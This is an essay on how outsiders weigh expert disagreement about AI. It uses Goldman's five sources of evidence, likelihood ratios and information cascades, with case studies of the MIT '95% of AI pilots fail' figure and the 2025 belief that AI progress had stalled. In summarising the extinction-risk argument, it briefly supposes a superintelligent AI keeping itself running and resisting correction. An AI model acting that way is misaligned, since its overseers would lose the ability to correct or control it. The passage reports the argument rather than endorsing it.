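# Judging AI debates by consensus, track record and character: where these shortcuts go wrong

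## How outsiders judge a dispute they cannot settle themselves

The novice/expert problem is how someone who does not know a subject should decide whom to believe when experts disagree. Jurors face it when two expert witnesses contradict each other, and patients face it when a second opinion differs from the first. Over the past few years, a large part of the public has come to face it with artificial intelligence (AI), where well-informed people disagree about matters as basic as whether the technology might kill everyone.

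Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) pairs two chief executives who both know a great deal about AI. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds the AI model Claude, warns that AI could wipe out humanity. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that such models run on, calls this nonsense. To settle the matter personally, a reader would need a fair amount of machine learning, some economics, some philosophy about what it means for a machine to have goals, and ideally a look at systems that the companies have not released. This would take years, and the systems would change in the meantime. Press coverage does not fill the gap either. Linehan complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that it leaves readers short on answers.

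Outsiders take shortcuts, judging by what everyone they read seems to think, by which side was wrong before, or by what sort of people are on each side. Published writers do this too, and they reach quite different conclusions. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) appeals to both past errors and character, arguing that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) takes predictions of superhuman AI seriously partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records do.

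### Who disagrees with whom

A camp is a loose group of people who share a broad view on AI and whom others tend to praise or blame together. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. That is closer to the truth than the usual picture of two camps, for and against, partly because the two-camp picture mixes up the question of how capable AI will become, and how soon, with the separate question of how dangerous a very capable AI would be.

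Alarmists, meaning here people who warn of a catastrophe, whether or not they are right, mostly expect AI to be both very capable and very dangerous. Williams summarises a common view of its capability. Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress dramatically. This will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and the world will change radically very soon afterwards. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the argument for danger. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do, and almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running and gather resources. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore resist correction, and if it were much smarter than people,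 it would win. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all endorsed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The agreement does not go much further. *A guide to the AI tribes*, by Justen, reports that some people in the AI safety camp regard Anthropic as a hypocrite for building what it warns about, while others regard it as a cautious builder that might prevent disaster. Accelerationists share the alarmists' high expectations of AI but reject the alarm. They believe that people will die during a delay whom AI could have saved, and that safety rules mainly protect big incumbents from small competitors.

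A skeptic about capability doubts that AI can do, or will soon do, what others expect of it. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024) describes a group of cognitive scientists with a fairly precise version of this doubt. They hold that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, match patterns well but are relatively weak at reasoning, forming abstractions and solving novel problems, and that more data and computing power alone will not get them to human-level generality. Many in the group expected progress by other routes, and Riley, himself a skeptic, objected strongly to the idea that skeptics think AI is fake. Much of that list of weaknesses is now out of date. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The doubt that remains strong is about speed and scale.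 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI is a "normal" technology, transformative as electricity and the internet were. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to doubts of this kind, thinks the best of them do not overturn the predicted direction of change.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Someone could share her doubts about the danger and still expect superintelligence next year. The ethics camp, whose best-known figure is the researcher Timnit Gebru, argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Someone could accept that argument and still think the extinction risk is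 real. Many people fit no camp. Justen points out that the "normal technology" view has readers but no conferences or lobbyists, and that in 2025 the nationalist commentator Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both fought a ban on state AI laws. He warns that even when people do belong to a group, a rough affiliation is not enough to know their exact beliefs.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

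The standard modern treatment of the outsider's problem is *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), by the philosopher of knowledge Alvin Goldman. He traces the problem back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman asks whether a novice can be justified in trusting one supposed expert more than another when the two contradict each other. He deliberately makes the problem hard by assuming that the novice has no opinions in the field, or none that he trusts enough to use, and that limits of time, cost or ability keep him from becoming an expert before he has to decide.

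John Hardwig, another philosopher, had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is always blind. Goldman's answer is that a novice can lack the expert's reasons and still have reasons of his own for thinking that the expert has good ones. He lists five places to look for them:

1. the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
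3. appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
4. evidence about the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

A novice will find it hard to judge a dispute by the experts' arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if he can. Expert arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and the novice is also badly placed to judge whether the premises support the conclusion. He can sometimes learn something from how the exchange goes. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never offers one, that is some sign that the first knows more, even if the novice cannot assess any of the rebuttals. Goldman calls this indirect justification and treats it warily. A quick, smooth reply may come from having thought the objection through or from professional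 experience in debating.

Agreement from other experts adds weight only to the extent that they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement too, since the people who award a degree certify that the candidate has mastered what they themselves think fundamental. Both are harder to use for AI, where experts are divided between industry and academia. Justen cites figures that put the share of new AI doctorates joining industry at 71% and the share entering academia at only 20%, whereas the split was roughly equal in 2011. Many academics doubt that human-level AI is near, and many people in industry think those academics are out of touch. A novice who wants to count expert opinions must first decide whose to include, but that already takes some knowledge of the field, a circularity that Goldman's list does not remove.

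Interests are easier for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. (Some of that gap might be innocent, if companies tend to fund studies of drugs they already have reason to think well of.) If only one of two experts has a conflict of interest, meaning a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true, Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. Often both have one. Amodei sells AI and Huang sells the chips for it, so their business interests give a novice little reason to trust one over the other. A whole research community may also exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which is much harder for a novice to detect. Justen discloses in his guide to the camps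 that he works at a journalism center whose funder is a major player in the story he tells.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source. Novices can check an expert's past claims, even if they presumably could not judge them when they were made, because time can turn esoteric statements, which only experts can judge, into exoteric ones, which anyone can. Hardly anyone now can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such things right evidently has a method that others lack, especially where there were many possible answers and luck is a poor explanation.

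In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Few outsiders could have assessed it then, but now anyone can compare it with what happened, and Williams judges that it has held up surprisingly well. A track record has to include all of someone's checkable predictions, including the misses, so one good forecast isn't enough. Goldman concedes that novices only occasionally have access to such a record.

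### What the shortcuts leave out

The three popular shortcuts are rough versions of items on this list. Going by what everyone seems to think is a version of looking for agreement among experts, but without requiring that the people agreeing be experts, and usually without checking how they came to agree. "Everyone" here means the people who turn up in a person's feed, the stream of posts, articles and conversations selected by software, acquaintances and the person's own habits.

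Judging a dispute by which side was wrong before is a version of checking track records, but it looks at a side instead of a person and at a few memorable failures instead of the full record. Alarmists did not all predict the same things, and neither did skeptics, so one person's wrong prediction may reveal very little about others in the same camp.

Outsiders who judge a dispute by the people on each side usually start with their interests and biases, and sometimes their credentials, then tend to move on to other facts about them. *AI Risks*, an essay Schneier wrote with Nathan Sanders in October 2023, advises readers to look past the immediate claims and decode the motives behind them. Some of the motives it discusses are financial, such as the commercial advantage that large companies might get from regulation, and a novice can legitimately consider those. But the essay also notes that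 the philosophies behind some of the warnings are popular with the cryptocurrency crowd, and names a disgraced billionaire. It is much less clear how that bears on whether the warnings are true. Replies that address the person instead of the claim are ad hominems, and only some of them are informative.

Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". He thinks novices can sometimes be justified in preferring one expert over another, but that their situation is often daunting. If he is right, it would be a mistake to dismiss the shortcuts as fallacies. It is more useful to find out when each one provides information, and how much.

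### Measuring how much a fact should count

The likelihood ratio is a measure of this. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way. The ratio enters into reasoning through Bayes' rule, which University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives in the form that uses odds:

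```
posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds
```

Prior odds are the odds before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Yudkowsky (2016) gives a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, where a population has one sick person for every four healthy ones. The prior odds that a given patient is sick are therefore 1:4, a probability of 20%. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The positive result more than doubles the probability that the patient is sick, but he is still more likely to be healthy.

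A speaker can take the place of the test. If H is some claim and X is an expert, then learning that X believes H has the likelihood ratio

```
P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)
```

and Goldman uses this same expression in his analysis. Suppose a reader starts at odds of 1:4 on some claim about the dangers of AI, and then the head of an AI company endorses it in public. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that this person would endorse it with probability 60% if it were true and 40% if it were false, since warnings attract attention and investors in either case. The ratio is 1.5, the odds go to 1.5:4, and the reader moves from 20% to about 27%. If the executive would have said the same thing regardless, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 20%.

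Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but estimating them forces the reader to ask what the speaker would have said if the claim were false. It also guards against the common mistake of treating a discredited speaker's claim as evidence for the opposite. Discrediting a speaker moves the ratio toward 1, but does not by itself move it below 1. Suppose Ball is completely right that people who work in AI predict badly and have compromised judgment. Then their warnings are not evidence either way, and a reader who had relied on them should return to whatever he would have thought without them. The warnings would be evidence that AI is safe only if people in the industry were *more* inclined to warn when there is no danger than when there is, which is a strange thing to believe and would need its own evidence. Similarly, if a skeptic has announced every year that AI progress is about to stop, this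 year's announcement is not evidence for or against a stop.

### Argument and testimony

So far, the listener has relied only on the speaker's conclusion, but speakers also give reasons. An argument gives reasons the listener can check, while with testimony the listener has to take the speaker's word. Most public statements about AI mix the two, and they work differently when a listener combines them.

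An expert's belief is informative because of where it came from. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it; experts come across the evidence, and it changes their minds. An outsider who learns only that the expert believes the claim can infer that some such evidence probably exists. But suppose the outsider gets hold of the evidence itself and is able to judge it. The expert's belief was useful as a sign of that evidence, and there is now little left for it to be a sign of. In the language of probability theory, the evidence "screens off" the belief:

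```
P(claim, given the evidence and the expert's belief) ≈ P(claim, given the evidence)
```

A listener who knows that a distinguished expert believes something can still learn a lot from hearing the expert's reasons.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how checking a claim can completely remove the need to trust its source. When the proof was announced, outsiders had the word of a man whose employer stood to gain enormously from being believed, and a suspicious reader could reasonably discount it for that reason. Then other people ran the proof through software that checks every logical step, and it passed. Anyone who has done this can judge the theorem without considering the author's reputation or his employer's share price. Most readers have not done it and must trust reports that the check succeeded, but those reports come from several independent people and describe a test that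 others can repeat, so believing them requires much less trust than believing the original announcement did.

Few arguments about AI come in a form that a computer can check, and few listeners check even the ones they could. Goldman gives three reasons why a novice who has heard an expert's argument is still worse off than the expert. The novice usually lacks some of the premises, is less able to tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections that might defeat the argument or the replies to them. The argument a person gives in an interview is also often a small part of what convinced them, and people are not very good at noticing when they have failed to follow something technical. A listener in this position has checked only part of the argument and still relies on the speaker's credibility for the rest.

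That remainder is much larger for some claims than for others. Someone who hears that a current model can do a certain kind of task can often check by giving it the task. The claim that a superintelligent system would resist being switched off rests on the chain of steps that Swoboda and colleagues set out, and no one can yet test the last of them, because no such system exists. Even experts have to rely on partial evidence and judgment there, and a novice who wants to know how far to trust their judgment has to rely on Goldman's other four sources.

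## August 2025: one statistic and the belief that AI had stalled

In August 2025 two beliefs about AI spread quickly among people who follow the news. One was that 95% of companies' AI projects fail, and the other was that AI had more or less stopped improving. Someone who judged by apparent consensus would have adopted both. An outsider usually can't check whether such agreement meets Goldman's condition of independence, but for much of this coverage it is possible to trace who got their claims from whom.

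### The report behind the number

The 95% figure comes from a single document, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), on how organizations use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote it for Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to find and deal with one another. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They labeled the findings preliminary.

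The most concrete result concerns custom tools, which are software that a company builds or buys for a specific task, such as reviewing contracts. Sixty percent of the organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. By comparison, 80% had looked into general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, 50% had piloted them, and 40% had put them into use.

The 5% is a share of all the organizations, including the 80% that never piloted a custom tool. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who audited the report, points out that a quarter of the organizations that did run a pilot succeeded (5% out of 20%). He compares counting the others as failures to counting people who have never been on a date as having bad marriages. He also notes how few organizations the 5% represents. If the figure comes from the 52 interviews, it is two or three of them. Three out of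 52 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 16%, which is too wide to tell a dismal result from a fairly ordinary one.

Challapally and colleagues did not keep to the narrow finding themselves. They open their summary by stating that 95% of organizations "are getting zero return", then say that 5% of integrated pilots are extracting millions in value, and later refer to a 95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions. These claims differ, since a pilot that saved its company $50,000 would produce a return but not millions in value. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor, objected that the 95% appears in one sentence with no detail on how the group arrived at it, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025). A year later Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, tried to reconstruct the number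 and concluded that nobody could do so.

What counted as a success is also unclear. The text under the chart with the 5% figure counts a tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and sustained effect on productivity or on profit and loss. The appendix instead defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, with returns measured six months after the pilot. The first definition relies on impressions given in interviews, while the second suggests measured financial results. Challapally and colleagues warn that definitions varied between organizations and that six months may be too short for complex systems, which would make the success rate look lower than it was.

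Wiblin overcorrects in places. He restates the finding as a quarter of custom applications quickly turning a profit. But the definition under the chart also counts productivity gains that never showed up in the accounts, and his figure of a quarter rests on the same two or three organizations as the 5%. (He works for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he has some stake in how seriously people take AI.) His more modest conclusion, that the study is too weak for anyone to learn anything new from it about AI in business, is better supported.

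According to the same report, workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal chatbot accounts for work, though only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. This is hard to reconcile with zero return. Fortune (2025) covered the finding on August 19, but people remembered the 95% figure instead.

### How the claim spread

Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, made the number widely known on August 18 through a Fortune newsletter for finance executives. Her headline turned it into a claim that 95% of pilots were failing. She wrote that the research rested on 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, but the report gives 52 and 153. She had spoken to Challapally, so the larger numbers may have come from him or from another version of the data. Six months later, Wiblin complained that Fortune had never corrected them.

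This mismatch makes copying visible. The same 150 and 350 appear in Gizmodo's *The AI Report That's Spooking Wall Street*, in Tech.co's *MIT Finds 95% of Enterprise AI Pilots Fail to Boost Revenues*, and in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Trap Behind AI Experimentation*, which business-school researchers adapted from their Harvard Business Review article. Writers who each read the report could all have given the correct numbers, which are on its second page, but they probably wouldn't all have made the same odd mistake independently. The report wasn't easy to open, though. According to Wiblin, when the story took off, the link led to a form that asked people for their personal details and their reasons for being interested.

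As the claim spread, reports changed what the 95% referred to. On August 20, Shibu narrowed it to projects that companies ran themselves (*Nearly 95% of Companies Saw Zero Return on In-House AI Investments*, 2025). A day later, Axios reported zero return for 95% of the organizations studied (*MIT study on AI profits rattles tech investors*, 2025). That same week, Sims wrote that almost no AI startups had achieved measurable gains (*MIT report says 95% of AI implementations don't increase profits*), although Challapally had told Estrada that some young startups were doing extremely well. By June 2026, Hicks was applying the 95% failure rate to AI "initiatives", a term that could include almost anything (*Why AI Transformations Fail*, 2026).

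Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) came out on August 19. Nine days later, THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025) opened with nearly the same sentences, so a reader who saw both could easily have counted them as separate confirmations.

A fall in tech stocks seemed to support the MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail. On August 19 the Nasdaq index fell 1.4%, Nvidia 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%, and Fortune (2025) suggested the next morning that the report had contributed. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks Hit By Concerns Over Future of AI Boom* (2025) quotes a Financial Times passage in which traders blamed the report for some of the declines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also just warned of a bubble, and Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots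 fail spooked investors*, thought that investors were looking for reasons to sell. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) cited the 95% figure again to explain tech stocks' bad August. If investors sold because of the headline rather than their own research, their selling is no further evidence that the headline is right.

Corrections came fairly early. On August 21, Kahn pointed out that NANDA might have an incentive to suggest that current AI methods don't work, since it was building an alternative, and that the report blamed the way companies used AI more than the technology. He also repeated the 150 and 350 figures. On August 26, Bordoloi (2025) argued in *95% Companies Failing with AI?* that everyone had misread the report. Neither correction stopped the number from spreading. James (2026) reported it as news in July 2026 in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered*,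 and Blake (2026) did the same on November 2 in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*. By then, even an accurate figure would have described tools from early 2025, which were several model generations old.

People who expect a great deal from AI had made the same kind of mistake a few months earlier. *MIT paper states fewer than one-in-ten firms see return on AI investment* describes a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics graduate student at MIT, which reported that researchers with AI assistance discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data. In both cases readers saw a lot of coverage of a striking number with a famous university's name attached, but very little of it came from anyone who had looked at the data.

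### Who said that progress had stalled, and why

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, and many people had expected a large improvement. Two days later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in his piece *GPT-5*. He had argued for years that making language models bigger would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of tasks.

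Newport gave the fullest version of the argument in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in The New Yorker on August 12. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had reported scaling laws, regular improvements in a model's performance as it grows and trains on more text. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to fit them. But according to reporting by The Information, a successor code-named Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The companies turned to post-training, which refines a model after its initial training, such as by rewarding it for good answers or giving it more computing time on hard questions. Newport compared this to souping up a car that someone has already built, and wrote that "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari". He also cited a paper from Apple, which found that the performance of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles beyond a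 modest complexity, and one from Arizona State University that called their reasoning a "brittle mirage".

Much of the coverage that followed featured the same few people. Newport quoted Marcus several times. Wilkins, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, led with what Marcus had told The New Yorker. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus then cited Newport's article, a Futurism story that named him, and several other articles as evidence that opinion had turned "almost everywhere all at once". The coverage had indeed changed, but some of it repeated his own view. In September, IEEE Spectrum (2025) put his verdict on GPT-5 next to the MIT report, which made two weak signs look like a pattern.

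Newport's view also reached people through several channels: the article, a summary on his website, a podcast episode (Newport, in *Ep. 367*), and a public radio interview, which Georgetown University announced in *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered*. In October, Interactivist's *What If A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This? (Rolls Eyes)* (2025) began with the blogger's remark that a number of friends had sent him the article that day. Several people had brought up the end of AI progress with him within a few hours, all because of one article.

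Some of the grounds for believing that AI had stalled were separate. Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, suggested in The Conversation (2025) that GPT-5 might mark the end of ever more complicated models, based on how it was built. Apple's experiments did not depend on Marcus, and neither did The Information's sources inside OpenAI. Quillette's *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence* (2025) describes a wave of posts from industry insiders who reluctantly gave Marcus credit. An admission against self-interest normally counts for more than agreement from an ally, but these insiders were all reacting to the same product launch in the same few days.

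### The best case for the stall

GPT-5 did disappoint people, including some who were not skeptics. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* describes a map of the United States on which GPT-5 had labeled states "Krizona" and "New Jefst", and mentions a lukewarm review by Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and is not known for dismissing the technology. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to get an older model back, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, while its competitor Grok 4 scored 16%.

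There were also deeper reasons to expect a slowdown. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a late-2025 post addressed to effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good), cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated that using reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, to get another jump as large as the one between GPT generations would take about a million times the total training compute of Grok 4. If he was right, post-training could not take over from scaling for long. The post also cites a survey in which most of the AI experts who answered doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, although those who answer such surveys may not be representative of experts in general.

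AI's measured usefulness also lagged behind its test scores. In July 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Other surveys also found slow business returns. Kahn mentions a 2023 finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and a 2025 finding by S&P Global that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. Deloitte polled more than 3,000 executives for its 2026 report, which The News International covered in *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026). News coverage seems to have distorted this number too, since Blake reports that 25% of organizations had moved at least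 40% of their pilots into production. These surveys measured very different things, but they had different respondents, so together they are much better evidence of slow adoption than the NANDA figure is, no matter how often people repeat it.

### What the measurements showed

Whether AI was still improving is a separate question from whether companies were making money from it, and the most direct measurements available that August suggested that AI was still improving. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimated the length of task at which each AI model succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was around five minutes for GPT-4 and around an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Four more months of growth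 at the same rate would bring it to about two hours and 14 minutes. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was about two hours and 17 minutes, with a wide margin of error.

Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, compared benchmark scores across generations that same month and found that GPT-5 was a major leap over GPT-4, as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. The difference was that OpenAI had released many more models in between, so users had already absorbed most of the improvement in small steps and compared GPT-5 with o3 instead of with GPT-4. Epoch also estimated that GPT-5 had probably taken less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. If so, its reception said little about what a much bigger model would do. (GPT-4.5 was the model that grew out of Orion, and it had disappointed people too, so this helps the optimists only so far.)

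Part of the confusion arose because ChatGPT passed each question to one of several models, some strong and some weak, so two people who said they had tried GPT-5 might have used very different systems. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who noted that GPT-5 at its highest setting ranked first on one independent index, but at its lowest setting ranked below the older GPT-4.1.

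None of these measurements settled the matter at the time. METR's tasks had clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike most office work, and Marcus cited a different METR study, which found that models did much better on coding benchmarks than in realistic work. Later results settled the question of capability. On ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5 had scored 9.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published that month. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month. Newport had expected that advances would be steady but gradual and that talk of superintelligence would come to seem unserious, but the past year has not matched those expectations.

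The stall view was partly right. The companies changed their methods because simply training bigger models was producing smaller gains than before, and Newport explained this well. But he wrongly inferred that the new methods would produce only narrow gains. Forecasts from the other side were also inaccurate. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within about six months, and the post about the bubble is right that nothing close to this happened on time. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the code at Anthropic in September 2026, but this was a year late and covers only one company.

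### What repetition is worth

How much a reader should have updated after seeing the claim ten times depends on whether the sources were independent. Suppose one source's report has a likelihood ratio of 2:1. If ten such sources are independent, meaning that one report doesn't help predict the others once we know whether the claim is true, their ratios multiply to 1,024:1. If nine of them copied the first and would have copied the claim whether or not it was true, each copy has a ratio of 1:1, and the total stays at 2:1.

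```
ten independent sources:    2 × 2 × 2 × … × 2  =  1,024   (1,024:1)
one source and nine copies: 2 × 1 × 1 × … × 1  =  2       (2:1)
```

Ten headlines look the same on a screen in both cases, but a reader who starts at odds of 1:4 ends up at 256:1 (more than 99% certain) in the first case and at 1:2 (33%) in the second.

Most real coverage falls somewhere in between, and there is a standard formula for how many independent sources a group of partly dependent ones is worth. Suppose n sources each give a numerical estimate, every estimate has the same error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

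```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

n = 100, ρ = 0.5:   100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5)  =  100 / 50.5  ≈  2
```

A hundred articles whose errors are correlated at 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number of independent articles can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred articles are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the limit is ten.

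The formula assumes that all the sources are equally reliable, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the reader takes a plain average. Coverage of the MIT report was less uniform, with a large cluster of near-copies and a few people who had read the document, and a sensible reader would give those few much more weight. The formula also applies to estimates of a quantity, so it gives only a rough idea of how far to discount a yes-or-no claim. Nobody knows ρ for a week of news. But a reader who can only place it between 0.3 and 0.7 still learns that a hundred articles were worth about one and a half to three and a half independent ones.

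Claims that arrive through a feed deserve a further discount, because the reader observes only that the feed delivered them. Software that picks stories for engagement, and friends who share whatever fits their outlook, might show a skeptic "95% of AI projects fail" with 90% probability whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing the claim is no evidence that it is true. The same applies to stories about scheming machines that reach someone who follows alarmists. An argument that the reader can check keeps its value even in a biased feed, but a reader who sees ten sound arguments for one side still can't tell how good the omitted arguments were.

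### Cascades

Sensible, careful people can still produce this kind of agreement. In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose but not why. At some point it becomes rational to ignore one's own evidence and follow the others. Economists worked out the theory in two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

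Suppose people take turns announcing whether a claim is true, and each has a private clue that is right two times out of three, which makes it 2:1 evidence. The first person follows her clue. Assume the second follows his too, even if it conflicts with hers and leaves the evidence balanced. If both announce "true", the third person infers that both clues favored "true", which is 4:1 evidence. Even if her own clue points to "false", the total is still 2:1 for "true", so she says "true". The fourth person realizes that she would have said this whatever her clue was, learns nothing from her, and is in the same position she was in, as is everyone who follows. Even when a hundred people agree, their agreement is only 4:1 evidence, because it reflects only the first two clues.

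Groups that decide like this settle on the wrong answer one time in five, no matter how many people join. If the same hundred people had each reported their own clue, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the experiment in 1997, using colored balls drawn from one of two urns as the clues. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which early choices made one possible.

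In the theory, cascades are fragile because everyone knows that the agreement rests on very little, so one good piece of public evidence should break it up. The 95% figure kept circulating despite corrections, so something besides rational copying was probably at work. A 2026 essay by Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of philosophers and students at Boston University, offers a possible explanation. They suggest that writers, academics and artists accept weak arguments against AI because they have reason to fear for their income and status, and that opposing AI also signals moral seriousness in their circles. In their account, the agreement then spreads to acquaintances who aren't threatened. Kumar and colleagues think it is natural and "probably rational" to endorse a criticism when respected people in one's network do. They say much the same about the executives on the other side,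 who in their view have come to believe their own hype.

### Whether people notice shared sources

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested whether readers discount repetition. In four experiments, participants read short articles that mostly agreed, for example about whether Japan's economy would improve. Some read four favorable articles that relied on four different primary sources, while others read four that all relied on the same one. Both groups also saw an unfavorable article. The two groups were about equally confident, although readers who kept track of sources should have been more confident when there were four. Confidence was similar even among participants who had just said that a consensus of independent sources is more believable than a consensus resting on one.

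Later work suggests that people are less gullible. In *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022), Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes suspected that participants had doubted whether the four different sources were independent. Four economists forecasting Japan's growth, for example, might well be using the same government data. When the experimenters stressed that the sources had separate data, and compared both groups with people who had seen no consensus, independent agreement did persuade people more. In *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (2018), Andrew Whalen, Thomas Griffiths and Daphna Buchsbaum used simple tasks in which participants could see who had learned what from whom. They found that people allowed for shared information much as they should according to a statistical model.

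So people seem able to correct for the dependence when they can see it, but in the news they mostly can't. Tech.co credited Fortune for part of its story, which is more than many outlets do, but a reader would still have had to check the sample sizes against the original report to find out where they came from.

### When dependent agreement still counts

Philosophers have argued about how far this discounting should go. Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for a follower who would believe whatever his leader believes, whether or not it is true. Such followers add no evidence beyond the leader's own belief, even if there are a thousand of them.

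David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), replied that real followers are rarely like this. They choose whom to follow, some of them choose well, and a choice made with some skill is evidence that the person chosen knows the subject. Jennifer Lackey went further in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). She argued that people can get a belief entirely from someone else and still hold it "autonomously" if they assess how reliable the source is, watch for contrary evidence and are ready to drop the belief. In her view, when several people have each done this, their agreement counts for more than one person's word, even if they all got the claim from the same source.

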